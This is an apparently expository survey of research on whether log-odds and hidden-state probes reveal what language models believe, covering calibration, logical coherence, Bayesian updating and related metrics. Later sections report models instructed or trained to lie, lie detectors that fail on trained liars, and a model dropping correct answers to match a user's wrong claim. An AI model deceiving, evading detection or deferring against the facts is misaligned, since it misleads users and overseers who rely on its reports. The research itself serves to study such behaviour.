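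The probe's score apparently doesn't come from logic alone. Comparing the words in the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, well below the probe's. But when the researchers removed the premises, a probe of the hidden states still reached 0.817 overall and 0.933 for negated conclusions. Many foils evidently sound less plausible than the true conclusions, regardless of the premises. Foils that swap the roles of two things are a better test because they use the same words. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The researchers report this control for the probe but not for the log-odds, which may also depend partly on plausibility.

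### A misplaced threshold, a missed verdict or no verdict

When a model's printed answers are no better than chance, comparing the two AUCs helps to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the log-odds | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Verdict that the readout misses | Near 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
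| No verdict found | Low | About equally low | None of these methods |

Real models can fall between these cases. On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B mainly has a misplaced threshold, but its readout also misses a little of what the probe finds. "No verdict found" means that a linear probe found none, and a more complex classifier might still find one.

The researchers tested the diagnosis on a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves. The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

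Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the log-odds and 0.581 for the probe, so there was hardly any verdict to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the log-odds reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.12, which is larger than any on the logic problems. The log-odds may therefore miss more when a model has only partly solved a problem than when it has solved it well.

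To test how much the prompt matters, the researchers also ran the logic problems with 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, the offset explained most of the changes in accuracy. The ranking was much more stable. For Phi-3.5-mini, the AUC of the log-odds stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across 18 prompts.

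The other 30 combinations used the letters A and B, and include the reversed ranking described earlier, where the 4B model's log-odds had an AUC of 0.03. That result fits none of the three diagnoses, because the log-odds reflected the verdict but with the wrong sign. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore a sign that the model has the information but the labels are reversed.

These results are limited because both tasks are artificial and in English, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. Few foils use exactly the same words as the true conclusion. The researchers also didn't edit the hidden states, so they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

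### Larger gaps in questions about facts

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found much larger differences. They let four open models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then tried to predict which answers were right. Their probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The output scores were P(True) and several summaries of the answer's token probabilities and logits. These are the AUCs for two of the models:

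| Model | Dataset | Best output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Winobias (pronouns and gender bias) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Winobias | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Most of these output scores measure how likely the model was to write certain words, not the log-odds of yes against no. P(True) is closer to a yes/no log-odds, but on Winobias it scored only 0.40 to 0.45 for Mistral, which is below chance. The model may have been misled, or the method may have measured its belief badly, so the Winobias gap is hard to interpret.

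The probes also lost most of their advantage on new datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the best logit score. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers concluded that the models have several separate ways of representing truthfulness instead of a universal one.

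Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a study specifically to measure knowledge that a model doesn't express. For each question, they take every pair of one correct and one wrong answer and count how often a score ranks the correct answer higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

K is like an AUC calculated within one question, except that ties count as failures. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states has a higher average K than every score based on its output.

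The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each of three open models generated 1,000 answers per question, and they added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell answers apart and not just recognise easy questions.

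The probe beat every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best output score was always P(True), calculated from only the probabilities of the letters "A" (correct) and "B" (incorrect). Apart from rounding, P(True) ranks answers exactly as the log-odds of A against B does.

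One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group", and this tie counted as a failure. All the P(True) values in the example fit the coarse steps of bf16, so rounding may have caused the tie. Log-odds calculated at higher precision could have broken it in either direction. The number of such ties is unclear, but they can only have lowered the K of P(True).

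In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the answer with the highest probability.

Other large gaps depend on a weak output score. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, then chose the candidate answer furthest along this direction. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy on four-option science questions rose from 41.0% to 61.1%. But the 41.0% came from comparing the average logprob per token of each candidate's text, which depends on phrasing as well as truth.

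The gain over the same baseline was largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. When Armstrong and colleagues calculated the direction from 50 TruthfulQA questions, accuracy rose by 38 to 52 percentage points in five models. A direction calculated from the science questions raised accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models.

### The gap on popular misconceptions

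TruthfulQA also stands out in a study by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*. For each of its 817 questions, the dataset provides correct answers and tempting wrong ones. The researchers had each model read these answers and compared several ways of telling the correct ones from the wrong ones:

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe without labels | Probe with labels |
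|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers and, like P(True), needs only the model's output. The output-based methods score between 0.44 and 0.64, while the supervised probes score between 0.80 and 0.94.

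The difference disappeared on ordinary questions. On datasets covering school science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B. A simple hidden-state classifier, which compares each case with the averages for correct and wrong answers, reached 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA in the same comparison, P(True) scored 0.48 and the classifier 0.93. The table shows a much higher P(True) score of 0.64 for the same model and dataset, so the output score seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up. Even 0.64 is about 0.3 below the classifier's score.

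Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the model confidently asserting the misconception. On their account, P(True) reflects what the model believes, but that belief is wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

Task type accounts for much of the disagreement. The log-odds does about as well as a probe when the model can work out the answer and no common misconception competes with it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested simple statements about things like cities and animals. For Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) and two kinds of probe all reached an AUC of at least 0.96. The researchers then added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, and trained new probes on the altered versions. All three scores fell as the text became less typical of the model's training data, but P(True) fell fastest, so it can fall behind the probes on the same facts when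 the wording is unusual.

**Answer format** can have an even larger effect. Jang and colleagues compared the log-odds with several probes when they changed what the answer words meant. For the ordinary question, their figures imply an AUC of about 0.79 for the log-odds and 0.81 for the probe. These are the AUCs under four other instructions:

| Instruction | Log-odds | Probe trained on this instruction | Probe trained on the ordinary question | The ordinary-question probe, corrected |
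|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "No" if the answer is right | 0.617 | 0.805 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| Say "False" if the answer is right | 0.593 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| Say "0" if the answer is right | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Say whether the answer is incorrect | 0.665 | 0.805 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The log-odds loses the most accuracy when familiar words take on the opposite meaning. A probe trained on the ordinary question does hardly any better, so access to the hidden states alone doesn't solve the problem. The hidden state also contains information about how the model has to phrase its answer, and the probe picks up some of this.

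The corrected probe removes that information. For each item, Jang and colleagues subtract the hidden state under one instruction from the state under another. The item is the same, so the difference reflects only the instruction. They find the few directions that recur in these differences, typically eight, and delete them from the probe. The correction needs no labels for right and wrong, and the corrected probe performs almost as well as one trained on the new instruction. With the same models and items, a study would have found a gap of about 0.03 if it used only the ordinary question and 0.14 if it used only the negated one.

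**Label quality** matters most when models write free-form answers. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write logical conclusions and first labelled them right or wrong by keyword. A score based on ten visible features, such as length and format, slightly outperformed the probe, with an AUC of 0.870 against 0.856. When two language models graded the answers more strictly, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and for the 4B model the visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 against the probe's 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, so an observer could recognise them without looking inside the model.

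This is a reason to be cautious about gaps in free-form answers, but it doesn't explain all of them. The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study were mostly short names, and their automatic judge agreed with human labels more than 99% of the time.

The gap between log-odds and probes is smaller in larger models on some tasks. It fell from 0.076 to about 0.01 on the logic problems, but it was still large on TruthfulQA for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a very small, old model such as GPT-2, a poor P(True) may only mean that the model can't handle a question about its own answer. Outsiders can't check whether the gap remains in the leading closed models.

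### Has the probe found the model's verdict or the right answer?

A supervised probe learns from labels that record whether statements are true, not whether the model believes them. Suppose every training statement has the form "X is the capital of Australia". If the hidden state records which city X is, the probe can learn from the labels that Canberra is right and Sydney is wrong, even if the model has not learned this. The probe would then outperform the log-odds because its training labels contained the answers.

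*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, so a model need not represent it. In its experiments, a hidden-state probe predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points more accurately than a baseline built from the prompt and the difficulty of the question, a difference within the variation between test runs.

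Holding out whole groups of facts prevents the probe from memorising answers. The small number of labels that some probes need is also evidence against memorisation. In Cho and colleagues' study, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the full AUC on GPT-2, which is too few to teach a probe the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. The model must already compute some feature that separates right answers from wrong ones. But that feature might be "sounds like a popular myth" or "is cautiously worded", either of which would separate right from wrong on TruthfulQA without representing truth. The researchers ruled out answer length, which had an AUC of 0.54 on its own. They also showed that the probe still worked on paraphrases, but this doesn't rule out the myth explanation, because a paraphrased myth still sounds like a myth.

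A probe that detects truth in general should also work on other datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA mostly did not, with average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. They fell below chance on a further dataset, HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least 1 billion parameters. This suggests that some of the information these models encode about correctness is common across tasks, but that a probe trained on one task relies largely on other information.

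In a similar test, Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success. By that standard, the probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe that responds to word associations would get negated statements backwards, so the larger model's results are evidence that its probes track something closer to truth.

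Probes can also be trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind the label-free column for TruthfulQA, looks for a direction that gives logically consistent scores to a statement and its negation. Its AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 for the two 7-billion-parameter models are far above those of P(True), so supervision can't explain the whole gap between probes and P(True). But more than one feature can be consistent in this way, and Jang and colleagues note that such methods may not find the intended one.

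Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction while it answered TruthfulQA questions. A strong push towards right answers lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and a strong push towards wrong answers raised it to 61%. Random directions made almost no difference, so the probe's direction does affect the model's answers. But if the hidden states clearly encoded which answer was right and the model only failed to output it, we might expect a larger improvement.

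Training a probe on the model's own answers is the most direct way to avoid teaching it the right ones. Jang and colleagues trained a probe this way on ordinary questions, then tested it on their negations. When negation made a model contradict its earlier answer, the corrected probe still agreed with the earlier answer. Such a probe can therefore recover a judgement that the log-odds for the negated question get wrong. But on ordinary questions it learns to reproduce the model's own answers, so it can't show that the hidden state contains the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

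## From a lean towards yes to a belief

Suppose a model gives "yes" a log-odds of 5 when asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" If that number measures a belief, it should measure more than how likely the model is to print "yes". A person who believes that Canberra is the capital also rejects the claim that it isn't, gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and goes to Canberra to visit the parliament. Philosophers have turned expectations like these into standards for belief in language models, and most of these standards can be tested using log-odds.

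### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires | A test on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct on facts the model should know | Score the two-way probabilities on settled facts |
| Coherence | Obeys logic and probability, and ignores rewording | Compare a statement with its negation, paraphrases and combinations |
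| Uniformity | The same reading works in every subject | Keep one prompt, threshold and scale for geography, arithmetic and medicine |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing output | Check whether related decisions change with it |

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these standards for representations inside a model, and they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. Log-odds meet the last standard too easily under forced choice, where they determine the answer by definition, so the test has to involve some other decision. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, the model is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher changed the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then chose the newspaper, that would be evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The equivalent for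 log-odds is that the values for "Do umbrellas keep people dry?" and "Should I take the umbrella?" rise and fall together.

No single standard is enough. On settled facts, true statements are also widely believed, so an accurate score may be tracking popularity. It is even easier for a score to be coherent without tracking truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained label-free probes on LLaMA 30B to give opposite scores to statements and their negations. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

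Probes trained with labels had the opposite problem. At the same layer, they classified 83% of scientific facts correctly but only 41% of the negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to just 53%.

### Negation, paraphrase, "and" and "or"

If the two-way probability of yes is a degree of belief, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. In log-odds, this means

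L(statement) + L(negation) = 0

A log-odds of 3 for a statement therefore requires −3 for its negation. Adding an offset of 2 to both gives 5 and −1. The signs still differ, but the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, which add up to 1.26. With an offset of 4, the values are 7 and 1, so yes is the more likely answer to both.

The negated-question correction doesn't help here. It takes half the difference between the two log-odds, which gives 3 and −3 whatever the offset was. Corrected scores always pass the negation test, so the test needs raw log-odds or an offset estimated another way.

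Negation tests don't require a known answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the number of stars in the Milky Way must be even or odd, though nobody knows which. The log-odds for even and odd should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and in a sensible model both would be near zero.

The log-odds should stay the same when a statement is paraphrased. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same scene. Some variation is inevitable, so the useful comparison is between the spread across wordings of one statement and the spread across different statements. If the two spreads are similar, a single log-odds value mostly measures the wording.

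Combinations of statements have to obey these rules:

- P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B), and can't be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose A has a log-odds of 2.2 (a probability of 0.90) and B has a log-odds of 1.4 (a probability of 0.80). "A and B" must then have a probability between 0.70 and 0.80, or a log-odds between 0.85 and 1.39. If the model gives "A and B" a log-odds of 0.94 (a probability of 0.72), "A or B" must have a probability of 0.98, or a log-odds of 3.9. These rules apply to probabilities, so the observer has to convert the log-odds first.

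Anyone who bets on probabilities that break the rules can lose money whatever happens. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, an agent gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, although exactly one of them must happen. Betting at those probabilities, it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1.00, a guaranteed loss that philosophers call a Dutch book. The models in that study broke the rules much more often across separate chats than within one. Filbry and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a persistent representation shared between conversations. Separate chats are the stricter test of belief, because the model can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones.

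### Updating on evidence

Beliefs should also change by the right amount when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is especially simple in log-odds:

log-odds after evidence = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Suppose an alarm sounds for 80% of faulty machines and 20% of working ones. The ratio is 4, so hearing the alarm should add log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds that a machine is faulty:

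| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.58 | 0.97 |

The probability rises by very different amounts, but the log-odds always rise by 1.39. A second, independent alarm with the same ratio should add another 1.39.

To run the updating test, the observer asks whether the machine is faulty, first without the alarm in the prompt and then with it, and subtracts the first log-odds from the second. A constant offset cancels in the subtraction, so a model with a strong yes-bias can still pass. The test does detect a stretched scale. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the same model's log-odds would move by 2.77. A model also needs to pass the negation test, which detects offsets.

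In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on pretrained models from five families. They compared pairs of options such as William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, rather than yes and no. They measured how likely the model was to complete "My favourite author is" with each name, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". They also took the likelihood ratio from the model, by measuring how probable that sentence was after each name. The test therefore measures a model's self-consistency rather than its accuracy.

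Across 6,460 comparisons per model, the updates were too small. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1 between the expected and observed change, but the slopes for the ten listed models ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At those slopes, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds between 0.41 and 0.67 to the log-odds on average. The direction of the change was right in 64% to 76% of comparisons. Larger models were more consistent, and the correlation between expected and observed updates rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in Qwen2.5 14B.

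Imran and colleagues don't know why every model moved too little. They suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less likely than the names. Noise in the estimated likelihood ratios would also flatten the slope. They didn't test post-trained models, which can err in the other direction. In Laubrock's study of AI-written text, most post-trained models overreacted to a stated base rate.

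*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to games with hidden information, using both the model's stated and internal beliefs.

Filbry and colleagues tested longer sequences with the game Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal. After each answer, they compared the model's probabilities with those given by applying Bayes' rule to its own likelihoods. Without reasoning, models drifted far from the rule within a few questions, and their final success rates were at least 30 percentage points below those of an ideal player. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with the rule for up to ten questions. A model that fails to update when it answers without reasoning may therefore have a belief but not have done the calculation needed to update it.

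Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether updating is necessary for belief, because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time.

### Scenarios with known chances

Tests of updating check changes in the log-odds. When the chance of an event is known, an observer can also check their level. For example, anyone who knows that a die is fair should believe to degree 1/6 that it will show a four.

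Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten tasks whose outcomes have known probabilities, including the coin flips described earlier. They asked for five responses to each task, then five more after adding words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". All the responses were valid except a few in which DeepSeek left out a colour or letter, but the token probabilities never matched the true ones. Both models rolled a four every time. When the prompt specified a fair die, GPT-4.1's average probability for four fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.30 to 0.59.

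These results are a warning against reading any token probability as a belief, but they aren't direct evidence of false beliefs about dice. A model told to "roll a six-sided die" has to produce a result, and it can know that all six faces are equally likely and still always choose four. *Are language models rational?* makes a related distinction between believing something to degree 0.99 and believing that its chance is 0.99.

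Toney-Wails and Wails describe an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues that comes closer to a test of belief. In one prompt, Billy reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the colour he grabs. The log-odds of "red" against "blue" should be log(17/99), or −1.76. Models from four families gave probabilities that didn't match the stated proportions and depended on the wording.

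### One belief behind many answers

Strict tests may be too demanding, since people also contradict themselves and change their answers depending on how a question is framed. Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore ask in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* whether a single number for each case can predict many different answers. The idea comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough.

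They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked the models 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. One question called for a probability, two for ratings, and 13 for decisions.

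Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. For example, a model might have to act if the probability of an event was above 33.3%. The same threshold applied if a bet gained two points when the event happened and lost one otherwise, or if a missed case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, and that for each yes/no decision

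log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

The offset α and the positive slope β depend on the prompt, and only z depends on the case, so the same belief can produce opposite answers under different prompts. For example, if β = 1 and z = 0.5, a prompt with α = 1 favours yes and one with α = −1 favours no.

They fitted the formula on some cases, then used some of a model's answers about a new case to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't improve the predictions. The formula also worked on new subjects and new kinds of decision, though much less well for weaker models. Weaker models also showed clear framing effects, and often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. GPT-5.6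 Terra mostly didn't show these effects.

In the best models, the answer to the simplest question, a single stated probability, recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from the full set of answers.

This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief. It isn't direct evidence about token log-odds, because Smolin and Wilder used only written answers. But their formula implies that if the model answered immediately, its token log-odds would be z distorted by the offset and slope of that one prompt. Measuring the log-odds under several prompts and checking whether one z per case reproduces them would be a stronger test than any single measurement.

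The belief may also belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Log-odds measured before the model reasons can't capture a belief that it forms only while reasoning.

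### Confidence and deference in conversation

In a conversation, different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions, then sent a second message that asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or disputed it. The disputing messages also proposed either a wrong answer or the right one. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions:

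| Second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood of the answer | Probe score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disputes, proposes a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disputes, proposes the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The likelihood is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The probe learned to predict correctness from the first answers, and Tran then left it unchanged. P(True) is the closest of the four measures to a yes/no log-odds.

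Tran argues that measures that respond to different messages can't all estimate one underlying confidence. Part of the disagreement arises because the model's answer can change between the two messages, and the measures then refer to a different claim. But the disagreement also appears when the answer stays the same. On 67 wrong answers that the model repeated exactly, the probe score rose by 0.40. Across all the answers that stayed wrong after the repeated question, P(True) rose by only 0.01.

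In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, the probe's score still rose for persistent errors on questions it hadn't been trained on, but it didn't reliably do so in four other models. These models are small, so the results don't contradict the finding that one belief predicts the decisions of much more capable models.

The same experiments show how readily a model can defer to a user. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of the 200 questions correctly, but it changed 77 of those answers when the user simply stated a wrong one.

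It can be rational for a model to change its answer after hearing from a user, because users often know things the model doesn't. Bayes' rule shows how much trust the change implies. If the user's remark moves the log-odds of the right answer from 3 to −3, the model is treating the remark as about 400 times more likely if that answer is wrong than if it is right, and few users are that reliable.

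P(True) suggests that in many of these changes the model deferred to the user without being persuaded. When the user disputed a right answer and proposed a wrong one, 30 answers went from right to wrong. P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on these questions, so it can't have averaged more than about 0.15 for the new answers. The model therefore mostly rejected these answers when asked to evaluate them. P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones as reliably as before, with an AUC of 0.86, while the AUC of the likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

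### When a model has instructions to lie

Log-odds describe the answer a model is about to give, which may differ from what it believes. A model playing a medieval astronomer may produce strongly positive log-odds for "Does the sun orbit the earth?" because the character would say yes. Researchers can measure this problem by instructing a model to lie.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven open models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with only "True" or "False". One prompt described the model as an honest assistant, one was neutral, and one described it as a dishonest assistant that must judge the statement incorrectly. The honest and neutral prompts gave similar results. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

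| Model | Affirmative, neutral | Affirmative, told to lie | Negated, neutral | Negated, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 10% | 94% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 16% | 96% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96% | 49% | 91% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 60% | 98% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 79% | 94% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96% | 92% | 91% | 61% |

A model that always lied when told to would score 0%. Llama 3.1 8B came closest. If its printed answers followed its log-odds, the sign of the log-odds must have flipped on at least 87% of the affirmative statements. Someone who saw only the log-odds under the dishonest prompt would conclude that the model was wrong about nearly everything.

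Long and colleagues then trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to predict the answer each instruction called for. The probes worked under all three instructions and did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual information and reverses the answer in later layers, though they acknowledge that the probes can't prove this.

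When a model is told to lie, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed. A probe trained only under that instruction therefore can't separate what the model represents as true from what it is about to say. Separating them requires comparing results under different instructions.

### What comparing instructions can expose

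*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

The same comparison works with log-odds. The following invented values are for a question whose correct answer is yes:

| What the model is doing | Neutral prompt | "Answer honestly" | "Answer incorrectly" | User suggests "no" |
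|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and reports it | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Knows the answer but defers to users | 4 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| Is sincerely mistaken | −4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Conceals the answer because of its training | −4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |

The comparison reveals when a model is deferring or obeying an instruction, because the log-odds change while the facts stay the same. It can't distinguish a sincere mistake from a trained-in lie that the model repeats in every framing. It also depends on the model following instructions. Mistral 7B mostly ignored the instruction to lie about affirmative statements, so the near-absence of a flip is not evidence of what it represents as true.

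Access to hidden states helps in some cases. For instance, the corrected probe of Jang and colleagues removes the part of the state that changes with the instruction, but it still relies on the instructions changing the state.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold one belief and say the opposite, and used their written reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney compared four lie detectors: one based on log-probabilities, two probes of hidden states, and a judge. In tests on 31 open models where a prompt caused the lying, all four did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the log-probability detector and both probes did much worse. Only the judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because it read the same reasoning that Cooney had used to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support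 high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Levinstein and Herrmann explain why more prompting can't remove this limit. A model can base its response on anything in the prompt, including a request for honesty, so no wording lets an observer see what the model "really thinks" independently of the exchange. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) also found that some open models can mislead without saying anything false. The model could sincerely assign high log-odds to the truth of every statement in such a reply.

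### Degree of belief or habit of speech?

*Are language models rational?* makes the most direct case for treating log-odds as degrees of belief. It argues that a model more confident in a proposition should be more likely to say yes when asked about it. Its full definition counts "yeah" and "indeed" as assent alongside "yes", and treats the two-way probability of yes as a practical approximation. The definition has the advantage that it applies to any proposition without requiring a trained probe.

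*Are language models rational?* attaches two conditions to its definition. The model must not have learned to lie, because the definition measures only the belief that answers reveal. The model must also have beliefs in the first place. The paper argues that a purely pretrained model generally doesn't, because its states are defective only if they predict text badly, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Training for truthfulness can change this by giving the model's states the function of being true.

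Post-training may turn the model's internal states into beliefs, but it also often makes the log-odds less well calibrated. The pretrained model's log-odds may therefore be better forecasts than the post-trained model's, even though, on this account, they don't measure beliefs at all.

Other critics deny that any of these numbers measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Emily Bender and her co-authors, who call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that combines words without reference to meaning. They also quote Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare model only predicts which words follow which. On this view, a log-odds of 5 is only a strong disposition to print one token.

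Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a model that represents which statements are true. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the parrot argument and the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. These replies show that models could have beliefs, but not that log-odds measure them.

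Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate that gap with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. The example is about probes, but it applies equally to recalibrated log-odds, which may be excellent forecasts even if the model doesn't use those probabilities.

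Suppose an observer asks a model whether a fair coin will land heads and, in a separate chat, whether it will land tails, and the model answers no both times with a two-way probability of 0.99. If log-odds are degrees of belief, the model believes each outcome to degree 0.01, and the two add up to 0.02 instead of 1. Anyone who holds that view has to call the model badly irrational about coins. Someone who treats log-odds as dispositions can say that the model tends to answer no when it has no grounds for yes, and can look for its beliefs about the coin elsewhere, such as in its bets.
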